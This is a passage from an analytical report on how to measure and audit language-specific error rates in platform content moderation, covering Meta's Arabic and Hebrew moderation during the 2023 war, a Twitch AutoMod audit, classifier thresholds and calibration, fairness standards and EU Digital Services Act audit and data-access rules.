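HateCheck began in English in 2021, and researchers extended it to other languages the next year as Multilingual HateCheck. It helps find specific weaknesses, such as failing to account for the word "not". But its sentences are much cleaner than real posts, and the HateDay results show that a high score can be misleading. None of the studies described here tests Hebrew.

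An auditor could write a matched test for Arabic and Hebrew. Suppose it has 200 harmless sentences, each with a version in both languages, and a classifier produces these results:

| Result | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|
| Flags both versions | 12 |
| Flags only the Arabic version | 18 |
| Flags only the Hebrew version | 6 |
| Flags neither version | 164 |

The false positive rate on the test is 15% in Arabic (30 of 200) and 9% in Hebrew (18 of 200). To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the 24 pairs in which the classifier treated the two versions differently. The classifier wrongly flagged only the Arabic version in 18 of these pairs and only the Hebrew version in 6. If language made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. Matching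 the sentences removes differences in subject matter, which would otherwise make the comparison less precise.

The auditor should also vary who the sentence is about. For example, they would test a message mourning a Palestinian child and the same message about an Israeli child, each in Arabic and Hebrew. If the classifier flags the Palestinian version in both languages, retraining it only on Arabic would not solve the problem.

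Translation can bias such a test, because a professional translator may turn casual Hebrew into formal Arabic, which the classifier probably handles better than Palestinian dialect. Half of the sentences should therefore come from real posts in Palestinian Arabic and half from real posts in Hebrew, with native speakers translating in both directions. The translators should also check that both versions of a sentence break the same rule or that both follow it. *Shaheed* has no Hebrew equivalent with the same range of uses, so it needs a separate test within Arabic.

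Even a perfect set of test sentences would only show that the classifier treats those sentences differently. It could not give the false positive rate for all Arabic posts. Meta would also have to run the test on its own system or let someone else do so.

### Posting test messages on Twitch

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues tested a platform's live moderation system by posting messages themselves. They wanted a platform where they could adjust the moderation software and nobody outside the team would see the hateful messages. Of the 43 large platforms they considered, only Reddit and Twitch, a live-streaming site, met both conditions. They chose Twitch partly because it shows why it blocked a message.

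The researchers created their own Twitch channels and set up three automated accounts. One posted messages in the chat, another recorded which messages appeared, and the third received notices when AutoMod, Twitch's moderation tool, blocked a message. They turned AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs to the strictest setting and posted more than 107,000 English comments from four hate speech datasets.

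AutoMod blocked only 22% of the hateful messages, and it also blocked 16% of the harmless ones. On two datasets of implied hate, it caught just 6% to 7%. The researchers then replaced the name of the target group with a slur in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed. AutoMod blocked all of them, which is strong evidence that it relied on particular words.

The same reliance on words also led to over-enforcement. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or supportive sentences with them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest one, although Twitch's rules allow such uses. The sentences were designed to be difficult, so the 16% figure from the wider test is a better guide to how AutoMod treats harmless messages.

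AutoMod also ignored the rest of the conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when the researchers posted them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. A system that works this way will misjudge comments whose meaning depends on the messages around them.

Testing with controlled accounts has its own problems. In an audit of AutoMod, Twitch's automated moderation tool, some messages disappeared without any notice from AutoMod, probably because an earlier filter had caught them. Twitch repeatedly banned the automated accounts, so the team had to create 30 developer accounts. Posting the messages also broke Twitch's terms of service. Each streamer can adjust AutoMod, so the results do not describe every Twitch channel.

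A similar test of Instagram would need accounts in the conflict region, because an account in London, for example, could not have detected the lower comment thresholds of October 2023. Researchers could post the same harmless comments from Ramallah and Tel Aviv, but new accounts that post hundreds of similar comments look like spam. They would also lack the followers, past strikes and hostile reports that affect real users. Testing for missed incitement would be harder still, because researchers should not publish threats where people in a war zone might see them.

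### Checking which posts disappear

Researchers can also save ordinary users' posts soon after publication and check later whether they are still online. This preserves the text of deleted posts, which a later collection would miss. In their follow-up to HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues used tweets that other researchers had saved about ten minutes after publication, and checked five months later whether they were still online.

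About 20% of the hateful tweets had gone. Twitter may have removed fewer than that, because the data did not distinguish its removals of individual tweets from users' own deletions. Twitter's account suspensions removed 8.6% of the hateful tweets. In Arabic, a similar share of the hateful tweets had gone, 17 of 76 (22%). But with so few hateful tweets in each language, the study could detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more.

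Account suspensions differed much more by language. Twitter had suspended 27% of the accounts in the Arabic sample, compared with 11% in English and 2% in Spanish. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as follower and tweet counts, Arabic accounts were still about 12 percentage points more likely than English ones to be suspended. Twitter had suspended only 12% of the Arabic accounts that had a hateful tweet in the sample.

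Many of the suspended accounts may have been spam, so these figures do not prove that Twitter wrongly punished Arabic speakers. Across all languages, when a suspended account's sampled tweet was neutral, scams made up on average 23% of its other tweets that day, compared with 0.2% for similar accounts that Twitter had not suspended. The study does not break this result down by language, so it cannot show how much of the Arabic gap came from spam. To find out how many suspensions were wrong, an auditor would need Twitter's reason for each one and the posts it was based on.

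## Judging whether a gap between languages is unfair

Suppose an auditor with access to a platform's logs finds that the platform hides 1% of innocent comments in language A and 6% in language B. The gap might come from the classifier, the threshold, the written policy, the human reviewers or the subjects people write about. The auditor has to separate these causes before judging whether the gap is unfair. If the platform chose a harsher setting for language B, it needs to justify that choice, but if its classifier is weaker in that language, it needs to improve the classifier.

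### Splitting the gap into its causes

The threshold is the easiest cause to isolate, because the auditor can apply a different threshold to scores the platform has already recorded. In this example, the platform hides comments in A at a score of 80% and comments in B at 25%.

| Language and threshold | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| A at 80% | 1% |
| B at 80% | 2% |
| B at 25% | 6% |

The threshold accounts for 4 points of the 5-point gap, and the model accounts for 1. The platform could quickly remove the 4 points by restoring the 80% threshold in B, but it would need a better classifier to remove the remaining point.

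The split between model and threshold can change with the order of the calculation. If a 25% threshold would raise A's rate to 3%, the auditor could compare both languages at 25% and attribute 3 points to the model and 2 to the threshold. The earlier calculation is more useful here because it shows what would happen if the platform stopped treating B differently.

The percentage point attributed to the model may instead come from the mix of posts. Suppose the classifier wrongly hides 0.5% of innocent comments on everyday subjects and 5% of those about the war, in both languages. If the war accounts for a ninth of innocent comments in A and a third in B, the overall rates at the 80% threshold are 1% and 2%, even though the classifier is equally accurate in both languages on each subject. The auditor can check for this by recalculating B's rate using A's mix of subjects, which in this example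 lowers it to 1%. Training the classifier on more of B's dialect would then do little, but making it better at war-related comments would help both languages, especially B.

The auditor measures the effect of human review by comparing the software's decisions with the final ones. If the software sends reviewers 1,000 posts that break no rules in each of languages A and B, and they wrongly remove 100 in A and 300 in B, the extra 200 mistakes come from the reviewers. Meta routes Arabic posts by dialect, which should reduce the part of a gap that reviewers cause, but it cannot help with comments that software hides on its own.

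If the auditor's reviewers judged comments by the written policy, the 5 points don't include any unfairness in the policy itself, such as the heavier effect of terrorism designations on Arabic speech. In a decision about Syria, the Oversight Board noted that Meta allowed calls for violence against listed groups but not against regular armies, whatever either side had done. The Board suggested that in such conflicts Meta could suspend strikes against accounts or reduce the limits it places on them.

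A platform may also blame the language itself for a weak classifier. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how far this is true in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They gave matched questions in 14 languages, including Arabic but not Hebrew, to 25 language models trained to assign a probability to each possible answer. The tasks included recognising harmful content. Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Language explained 60% of the variation in lost accuracy, and the base model developers started from explained 34%.

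The choice of base model mattered most in Tamil. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points there, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6. One developer's two models lost 15 points and 3 points, so a platform using the worse one could hardly attribute its loss to the language itself. In Arabic, the average loss was 4.1 points and the model families were within about a point of each other, so switching families would have helped much less.

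### What a score of 25% means

With a calibrated classifier, a quarter of the comments that score 25% break the rule, so a comment just above a 25% threshold is three times as likely to follow the rule as to break it. A comment just above an 80% threshold is four times as likely to break the rule as to follow it.

If the scores are calibrated, a threshold implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let s be the score, M the harm of missing a violation and W the harm of wrongly hiding an innocent comment. Hiding a comment does less expected harm than leaving it up if

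s × M > (1 − s) × W.

At the threshold the two sides are equal, so M ÷ W = (1 − s) ÷ s. An 80% threshold makes sense if a missed violation does a quarter as much harm as a wrongly hidden comment, a 40% threshold if it does one and a half times as much, and a 25% threshold if it does three times as much. Meta may not have reasoned this way in October 2023, when it used 40% across the region and then 25% for Palestinians. But anyone who defends those settings on grounds of harm has to believe that a missed violation from the Palestinian territories was twice as serious as one from Israel, relative to the harm of wrongly hiding a comment.

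None of this holds if the scores are not calibrated for the dialect. If only 10% of Palestinian comments with a score of 25% break the rule, the platform hides nine innocent comments at that score for every violation, but if half of them do, it hides only one. To check calibration, an auditor could have native speakers judge 400 comments with scores close to 25%. If the scores are calibrated, about 100 should be violations. If the reviewers find only 40, the true share is about 10%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 13%.

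Published tests give good reason to check calibration, which researchers often measure by expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined models that screen users' prompts to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. These models tended to be overconfident, and even the best had average errors of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reported a lower error of about 9% for a newer model, LLaDA-Guard, but found that some of the strongest classifiers still gave unreliable probabilities. A classifier can rank posts well from harmless to harmful and still assign them the wrong probabilities.

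Calibration also tends to get worse outside English. Du and colleagues found that in Arabic, accuracy fell by 4.1 points but confidence by only 1.8, and all 25 models became more overconfident. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 92.4% in Arabic and 90.0% in Tamil. In Swahili, overconfidence on questions about harmful content grew by 11.6 points. These results probably understate the problem, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English questions, and such translations were easier for the models than human ones. Earlier studies also found worse calibration in languages with little training data, although *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) points out that those studies compared languages at different levels of accuracy.

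Moving from classifiers to general language models may not solve this. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) cites research in which training models to follow instructions in widely used languages made them more confident in low-resource ones, without a matching gain in accuracy.

Platforms can correct much of the error with a few hundred labelled posts per language. When Du and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language using 200 labelled questions, accuracy returned to 94.7%, but the models could answer fewer questions on their own. They answered 85% at the required accuracy in English and only 60% in Tamil. A platform would have to send the remaining posts to human reviewers or leave them alone.

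### Can a crisis justify a lower threshold?

Meta faced a real emergency in October 2023, when comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories increased five- to tenfold, according to Ynetnews. A larger share of hateful comments might justify a lower threshold, but more comments alone would not. Suppose violations rise from 1% of comments to 5%, and both the violating and the innocent comments otherwise look the same as before. The odds that a comment breaks the rule rise from 1:99 to 5:95, or by a factor of about 5.2. For a comment with a score of 25%, the odds rise from 1:3 to about 1.7:1, which means a 63% chance of being a violation. Most comments near the lower threshold would then deserve to be hidden.

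But innocent comments also get higher scores in wartime, which can push the true share of violations at a given score back down. Meta could have learned which effect was larger by having people review a fresh sample from the first week.

Meta had other arguments too. According to the Wall Street Journal passage that Warren quotes, it had used similar "temporary risk response measures" in earlier wars and during the US Capitol riot in January 2021, so it did not invent them for Palestinians. Hiding a comment does less damage than deleting a post or suspending an account. Meta also withheld some strikes, but the waiver for videos that matched a bank would not have helped someone whose post a classifier removed at a lower score.

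Using the lowest threshold in one territory is the hardest part to defend. According to Ynetnews, the 40% threshold had worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt. Lowering it further for Palestinians penalised innocent people for their neighbours' comments. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* quotes a Meta employee who wrote in an internal forum, "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment." Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world, but it was not running its Hebrew hostile speech classifier on Instagram comments. Shtaya argued that incitement left up on Meta's platforms had contributed to settler attacks on Palestinians in the West Bank, but did not trace any attack to particular posts.

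How long the measures lasted matters because the reasons for them changed. In the Al-Shifa case, the Oversight Board accepted that a crisis can require exceptional temporary restrictions. But it distinguished November, when the video from Gaza was posted, from the early aftermath of 7 October, when attackers broadcast their atrocities on social media. By November, journalists had little access to Gaza, internet connections were unreliable and ordinary people's posts had become an important source of information. The Board concluded that safety concerns did not justify erring towards removing graphic posts that documented possible war crimes. It considered it disproportionate even to exclude the restored video from recommendations to adults.

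Some of that testimony may be permanently lost. Meta told the Board that it kept rule-breaking content for one year, so a video it wrongly removed in October 2023 could have disappeared from its records before it publicly said it had reversed its emergency measures. Omar el Qataa, a photojournalist in northern Gaza, told the BBC that footage of a massacre would not spread because it was too graphic. The risk of losing testimony is a strong objection to lower thresholds for removing videos, but a weaker one to hiding comments, because few comments document anything.

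Article 19(3)'s test of necessity and proportionality and the ban on discrimination together provide a way to weigh these arguments. Applying them requires evidence that Meta would have in its own records.

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the lower threshold reduce harm? | Views of violating comments before and after each change, by territory |
| Would a milder measure have worked? | Results at thresholds between 25% and 40%, or from sending those comments to reviewers |
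| Was the benefit worth the cost? | A labelled sample from each range of scores, with the seriousness of each violation |
| Did Meta treat similar surges alike? | The level of hateful comments that led to each change, including comments in Hebrew |
| Did the measure last longer than the surge? | The date of each change and weekly estimates of prevalence |

Labelled samples from each range of scores would be especially useful, because a total can hide what the last change achieved. Suppose people in one territory write 100,000 comments, of which 4,000 break the rules, and the scores are calibrated:

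| Change | Extra violations hidden | Extra innocent comments hidden | False positive rate afterwards | False negative rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 80% | 900 | 100 | 0.1% | 78% |
| Cut to 40% | 1,200 | 800 | 0.9% | 48% |
| Cut to 25% | 960 | 2,040 | 3.1% | 24% |

At the 25% threshold, 49% of all hidden comments are innocent. Of the 3,000 comments hidden by the second cut to the threshold, 68% are innocent, whereas the first cut hid more violations than innocent comments. The second cut might still be proportionate for a few days if most of the 960 violations it hid were threats against identifiable people. It would be very hard to defend if most were insults, or if Palestinian Arabic speakers could have reviewed the 3,000 comments.

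On the public evidence, the cut to 40% across the region is easier to justify than the further cut for Palestinians. Meta explained that it wanted similar results everywhere, but that doesn't establish whether 25% was necessary to achieve them or how many people had innocent comments hidden as a result. Meta should have to show both, since outsiders don't have the scores or the hidden comments.

### Comparing standards of fairness

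People can agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether the result is fair. Four standards of fairness lead to different decisions about language B.

| Standard | What the platform would do in B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thresholds | Return to 80% | B still has twice A's false positive rate |
| Equal false positive rates | Raise the threshold above 80% until the rate falls to 1% | More incitement stays up |
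| Equal expected harm | Set the threshold by weighing wrongful hiding against missed violations | People disagree about the weights |
| Maximum error rates | Bring both kinds of error below a fixed limit | Someone has to choose the limits |

Anyone can check whether thresholds are equal, and requiring equal thresholds would have ruled out the separate setting for Palestinians. But the same threshold can give very unequal results. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) describes a system that sorted news articles by topic in 16 African languages. The system labelled an article itself when it was confident enough and otherwise left it to a person. With one threshold for all the languages, it met its 90% target on average, but only 79.5% of the labels it gave Somali articles were right. A separate threshold for Somali raised this to 94.4%, but the share of Somali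 articles that needed a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%.

A platform can equalize false positive rates without helping anyone who speaks B. It could lower the threshold in A until it wrongly hides 6% of innocent comments there too, which would mean hiding 5,000 more of every 100,000. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for making a system more equal by serving the better-off group worse. They argue that many technical methods for fairness do this because they measure only the gap between groups, not how well each group fares. Lowering the threshold in A would at least catch more violations. Replacing A's classifier with a less accurate one, or sending posts in A to reviewers who barely know the language, would be a purer case of levelling down because it would lack that benefit.

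Raising the threshold in B also lets more violations through. Suppose the platform misses 20% of violations in B at a threshold of 25%, 50% at a threshold of 80%, and 65% at the still higher threshold needed to match A's false positive rate of 1%. If B has 1,000 violating comments, going from the lowest threshold to the highest raises the number missed from 200 to 650. The people those comments threaten would be in more danger, even though the false positive rates would look fair.

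Meta's figures illustrate the trade-off. The company estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then turned off some error-prone systems, raised thresholds and sometimes required several layers of review. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that these and other changes halved enforcement mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to its effort to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more of this content. Most other types of violation remained about as prevalent as before, so a large fall in wrongful removals does not always leave users much more exposed to harmful content.

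Averages for all users may not reflect the experience of the people whom hateful posts target. Instagram left up 93% of the hateful and extremist content that researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that fights antisemitism, reported to it, according to The Forward's *Moderation cuts leave most extremist, antisemitic content on Instagram unchecked, ADL finds*. The researchers chose what to report, so 93% is not Instagram's false negative rate, but it is a poor result for a platform that now relies heavily on user reports.

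Setting a maximum error rate for every language avoids most of these problems. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose something similar with "minimum rate constraints", which require a system to perform acceptably for each group and its developers to improve it for any group that falls short. In moderation, the limits should cover both kinds of error. Suppose they are 2% for false positives and 30% for false negatives. Language B exceeds the false positive limit at a threshold of 25% and the false negative limit at 80%. No threshold in between meets both limits, because the false positive rate stays above 2% until the threshold reaches 80%. The platform therefore has to improve its classifier or pay for more human review.

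For some languages, that could mean relying almost entirely on people. Vangala and Vangala also tested a system that sorted tweets as positive, negative or neutral, including tweets in two languages absent from its training data. With a shared threshold, it labelled 9% of tweets in Oromo and 17% in Tigrinya without human help, but only 34% and 38% of those labels were right, about as good as guessing. With separate thresholds, it sent at least 95% of the tweets in each language to a person. They deliberately used an inexpensive model, and the task was not hate speech detection, so a platform's own system might need much less help. They found that 100 to 200 labelled texts per language were enough to set a threshold, provided the texts resembled those the system would later judge. Thresholds designed for 90% reliability achieved only 80% on a different batch of tweets in Moroccan Arabic.

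Under a maximum false positive rate of 2%, a platform could still have a rate of 0.1% in Hebrew and 1.9% in Arabic. The fairest approach is probably to combine standards: limits on both false positives and false negatives in every language, the same threshold everywhere unless the platform can justify an exception, and an explanation of any large gap that remains. Exceptions made in a crisis should have an end date, and the platform should have to provide new evidence to extend them.

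### Reporting the gap

An auditor should report a gap as both a difference and a ratio, because either can mislead on its own. If a platform wrongly acts on 6% of innocent comments in one language and 1% in another, the rates differ by 5 points, and the first is six times the second. Rates of 0.06% and 0.01% have the same ratio but differ by only 0.05 points. In the first case, the platform might prefer to report that it leaves 94% of innocent comments alone in one language and 99% in the other, which makes the difference sound small.

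Each part of the gap needs its own interval. If the auditor has random samples of 2,000 innocent comments in each language, the 95% intervals for languages A and B are:

| Part of the gap | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole difference | 5 points | 3.9 to 6.1 |
| Ratio | 6 times | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Due to the threshold | 4 points | 3.1 to 4.9 |
| Due to the model | 1 point | 0.2 to 1.8 |

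The auditor can be confident that the threshold explains most of the gap. The model could contribute anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 2 points, so it would be worth reviewing more comments before asking the platform to rebuild its classifier.

The number of mistakes also says little about how much they hurt. Suppose the platform makes these mistakes for every 10,000 innocent posts and comments:

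| Wrongful action | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden comments | 40 | 10 |
| Removed posts | 5 | 10 |
| Suspended accounts | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 23 |

Language A has twice as many mistakes as language B, but B has more of the serious ones. If a removed post is as harmful as three hidden comments, and a suspension as harmful as s hidden comments, the total harm is 55 + s in A and 40 + 3s in B. Speakers of B are therefore worse off if a suspension is more than 7.5 times as harmful as a hidden comment. Most people who have lost an account would probably say it is. Publishing this break-even point lets readers decide for themselves how harmful a suspension is, whereas a single weighted score would hide the auditor's judgement.

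How long a penalty lasts also depends on whether the user can challenge it. BSR recommended that when Meta gives users a strike, it tell them more precisely how their post broke the rules, so they could make an informed appeal. Meta replied that it already did this in the vast majority of cases, and in December 2025 it said extending the practice was not a priority. An auditor should therefore report how many wrongful penalties the platform reversed in each language, and how quickly.

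The last requirement is to consider false positives and false negatives together. If one language has higher rates of both, its speakers are worse served however anyone weighs the harms. Often, though, each language has a higher rate of one error. In Chala's Ethiopian test, AfroXLMR wrongly flagged more harmless posts in Amharic but missed more hateful ones in Afan Oromo. If 1% of posts were hateful and the test's error rates held, then for every 100,000 posts in each language, the model would wrongly flag about 11,300 more in Amharic and miss about 470 more in Afan Oromo. Amharic speakers would be better served only if missing a hateful post did at least 24 times as much harm as wrongly flagging a harmless one. That may be true if the missed post calls for an attack on a village and the wrongly flagged post only waits for a reviewer, but it is much less likely if the missed post is an insult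 and the platform deletes the wrongly flagged one.

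## Who should verify the error rates

Almost every calculation described so far depends on a platform's logs, scores and threshold records. The platform also has the most to lose from a bad result, so someone outside it needs to check the figures. Possible outside auditors differ in what they can see, who pays them, what they may publish and whether a platform has to answer their questions.

| Verifier | What they can see | Who pays | What they may publish | Can they compel answers? |
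|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal quality team | Logs, scores and thresholds | The platform | Whatever the company approves | Only inside the company |
| Commissioned consultant | Whatever the contract allows | The platform | Whatever the contract allows | No |
| Oversight Board | Case files and Meta's answers | Meta | Decisions and opinions | No |
| Auditor under EU law | All relevant data and premises | The platform | A report, which the platform may redact | Yes, because the platform has a legal duty to cooperate |
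| EU regulator | Data, algorithms, staff and premises | Taxpayers and a fee on platforms | Decisions, without confidential details | Yes, with fines |
| Vetted researcher | Data approved for one project | Usually research funders | Results, free of charge | Only through a regulator |
| Civil society group | Public posts and users' complaints | Usually donors | Its own findings | No |
| Court | Evidence relevant to a case | The parties and taxpayers | Judgments | Yes, within that case |

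Meta's staff are closest to the data. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), the company first runs a new classifier without letting it act, while people check what it would have done. After launch, Meta regularly reviews random samples of decisions by software and moderators. This is much the same method an outside auditor would use, but employees can't publish the results without permission. The objections some of them raised in October 2023 became public only through leaks.

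A consultant may see internal data too, as BSR did, but BSR published no error rates and warned readers not to treat its report as an audit. The Oversight Board has more freedom to publish. Meta funds the Board, but the Board operates independently, according to Dawn's *Meta urged to lift ban on word shaheed*. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its recommendations. The Board picks cases that raise important questions, so no one can calculate an error rate from its decisions.

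Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, but only if it is relevant to the claim before them. Lawsuits can also delay other verifiers. An Irish investigation into X under EU platform law was on hold until the High Court rejected a challenge by the company and Elon Musk, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*.

Legal powers help only if people can trust the government that holds them. The Israeli and Ethiopian governments were each a party to one of the wars discussed here, and giving either one Meta's records could endanger the people whose posts an auditor wants to study. EU regulators are further from both conflicts and already have the power to inspect platforms' records.

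### What EU law requires for each language

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, including Facebook and Instagram. Platforms' reports should include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

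Article 42(2)(c) requires the largest platforms to break down their "indicators of accuracy" by "each official language of the Member States". The text published by the Council of the EU (2022) limits the duty to languages "for which automated means were used", but the copy in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* omits that phrase. In both versions, the duty covers only official languages.

Arabic, Hebrew, Amharic and Russian are not official languages of any EU country, so a platform can comply with Article 42 without publishing an accuracy figure for any of them. It has to publish one for Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not for Russian, which large minorities speak in Estonia and Latvia.

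Article 34 is broader. It requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks in the Union" every year, including risks to freedom of expression and non-discrimination, and to consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects". Many people in the EU post in Arabic, so a regulator could reasonably expect Meta to check whether its software wrongly removes their posts more often than other posts. The check might expose a weak classifier that Meta also uses in Gaza. But it could also miss errors there, because many Arabic speakers in France and Belgium use Maghrebi dialects, and a threshold set only for the Palestinian territories would not affect their posts.

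In a crisis, Article 36 of the DSA also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, require platforms to take special measures and report the measures' effects in numbers. The measures last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. However, the Commission can use this power only if the crisis seriously threatens public security or public health in the EU. The time limit also would not have ended the lower thresholds of October 2023, because Meta introduced those itself.

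### What Meta reports about Instagram

Meta's Instagram report for January to June 2025 uses the "automation overturn rate" as its indicator of accuracy. This is the share of automatically removed content that Meta later restored. The report also lists how many reviewers Meta had for each official language, and the table shows a selection.

| Language | Automation overturn rate on Instagram | Reviewers for Facebook and Instagram |
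|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6.1% | 3,045 |
| German | 7.1% | 635 |
| Maltese | 9.1% | 1 |
| Irish | 9.9% | 0 |
| Estonian | 16.8% | 3 |
| Dutch | 21.3% | 111 |
| Danish | 22.1% | 23 |
| Arabic, Hebrew, Amharic, Russian | Not reported | Not reported |

Meta has extra reviewers for EU content in other languages, but the report doesn't give their number.

The Danish rate is more than three times the Spanish one, but Meta's software could be equally accurate in both languages. If 30% of automated removals were wrong in each, Meta could produce these figures by reversing about three-quarters of its mistakes in Danish and only a fifth in Spanish. A low rate may mean that the software is accurate, that few people appeal or that reviewers fail to recognise mistakes. Meta calls the rate a "directionally approximate" indicator, because some restored posts were not errors and some errors are never restored.

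The report also gives an overall rate of 4.1%, which is lower than the rate for any single language. The overall rate combines Facebook and Instagram, while the language rates cover only Instagram posts that are not advertising or commerce. Comparing the Danish rate with the overall rate would therefore exaggerate the gap.

The figures on appeals are more revealing, although Meta breaks them down by rule, not by language. In the EU, Instagram users appealed about 14% of removals under the rule on dangerous individuals and organisations, and about 15% of removals under the rule on hateful conduct. Meta restored 52% of the appealed posts under the first rule (28,663 of 54,840) but only 16% under the second (34,975 of 217,371). These percentages are approximate, because some appeals concern posts that Meta removed in an earlier period, but the gap is large, and BSR linked the first rule to over-enforcement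 in Arabic. Meta should be able to calculate the same figures for Arabic posts.

Appeals provide almost no information about demotions. Instagram demoted 107,308 items as hateful conduct in the EU in those six months, and users complained about six of them. The overturn rate excludes demotions.

The report also counts government orders only from EU countries, listing 680 orders to act against content on Instagram. When Meta updated the Oversight Board in late 2025 on its reporting of government requests, it cited its DSA reports, which do not count requests from Israel.

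Since February 2026, platforms have had to use a standard template for these reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) described inconsistent data and reports so different in structure that readers could hardly compare platforms. The template should help with these problems, but someone still has to check whether the figures are true.

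### Annual audits

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the law's most significant innovations, because critics have long complained that transparency reports do more for companies' public relations than to hold them to account.

The platform pays the auditor and must provide all relevant data, open its premises and answer questions. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten consecutive years, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is either of the last two, the platform has a month to explain what it will change or why it refuses.

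The platform has three months from receiving the audit report to publish it. It may remove confidential information or details that could harm users or security. Regulators receive the full version with the reasons for each redaction.

Auditors do sometimes contradict their clients. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI rejected the company's argument that age checks across the whole site would push people towards less safe alternatives. But Pornhub again refused to introduce the checks, so even repeated negative opinions may not change a company's conduct until a regulator acts.

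The larger problem is that an Article 37 auditor checks whether a platform has met its legal duties, not how often its moderation errs in each language. Meta could earn a positive opinion on Article 42 by publishing a properly calculated overturn rate for all 24 official EU languages, even if half of its Arabic removals were wrong. Scott and Jahangir likewise caution that this year's documents do not establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

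An auditor could go further under Article 34 by examining how Meta assessed the risk to Arabic speakers and testing a sample of posts. The auditor could also look for contradictions between Meta's disclosures. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) proposes doing this for Instagram by checking whether the figures in a report agree with each other and with other DSA disclosures. These include a public database of the reasons platforms give users in the EU for each restriction. If the database had far more removals than the log an auditor received, the log would probably be incomplete.

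### Researchers' access in 2026

Under Article 40, researchers can apply directly to a platform for public posts, or ask a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" who can request internal data. Only the second route could provide removed posts, classifier scores or thresholds.

Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must ask for the data request to be changed within 15 days and propose an alternative. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

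The rules that put this into practice, known as a delegated act, took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). They provide for documentation such as logs of changes, and for secure environments where researchers can work with sensitive data, as *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, by Croatia's regulator HAKOM, explains. These logs would be particularly useful for studying moderation in wartime, because they could show when a platform altered its thresholds.

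National regulators had received 49 researchers' applications for data access by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later, they had approved none, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller also described platforms' catalogues of available data as underdeveloped and superficial, so applicants have to guess what a company records before they can request it.

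Much of the work falls on Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then subject to the strictest rules, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). These include Facebook and Instagram, because Meta's European company is in Ireland. The regulator has to weigh data protection, trade secrets and whether a project concerns systemic risk, and it can withdraw access later, as the law firm Matheson points out.

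Researchers must also use the data to study risks in the EU. They don't have to be based there, so a university team in Addis Ababa could apply. But a study of missed incitement in Ethiopia would not qualify on the severity of the danger alone. The team could instead study how Amharic hate speech affects Ethiopians living in Germany. A team studying Gaza could argue that wrongful removals deprive people in the EU of information about the war. A regulator might accept that argument, but researchers can't rely on it until that happens.

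### Meta's answer to the "Shaheed" opinion

The Oversight Board recommended in its March 2024 opinion on *shaheed* that Meta regularly publish how well its classifiers perform under the rule on dangerous organisations, so that readers could compare results across languages or regions. It also asked Meta to explain how it assesses the accuracy of its software and reviewers.

Meta agreed to implement this recommendation "in part". It described its checks in general terms and said it had recently begun measuring accuracy separately for different kinds of violation under the rule, which could help distinguish mistakes about neutral mentions from mistakes about praise. But Meta cited unspecified "limitations" and wrote of the classifier assessments that "we do not intend to collect and share this data". It now considers the recommendation complete.

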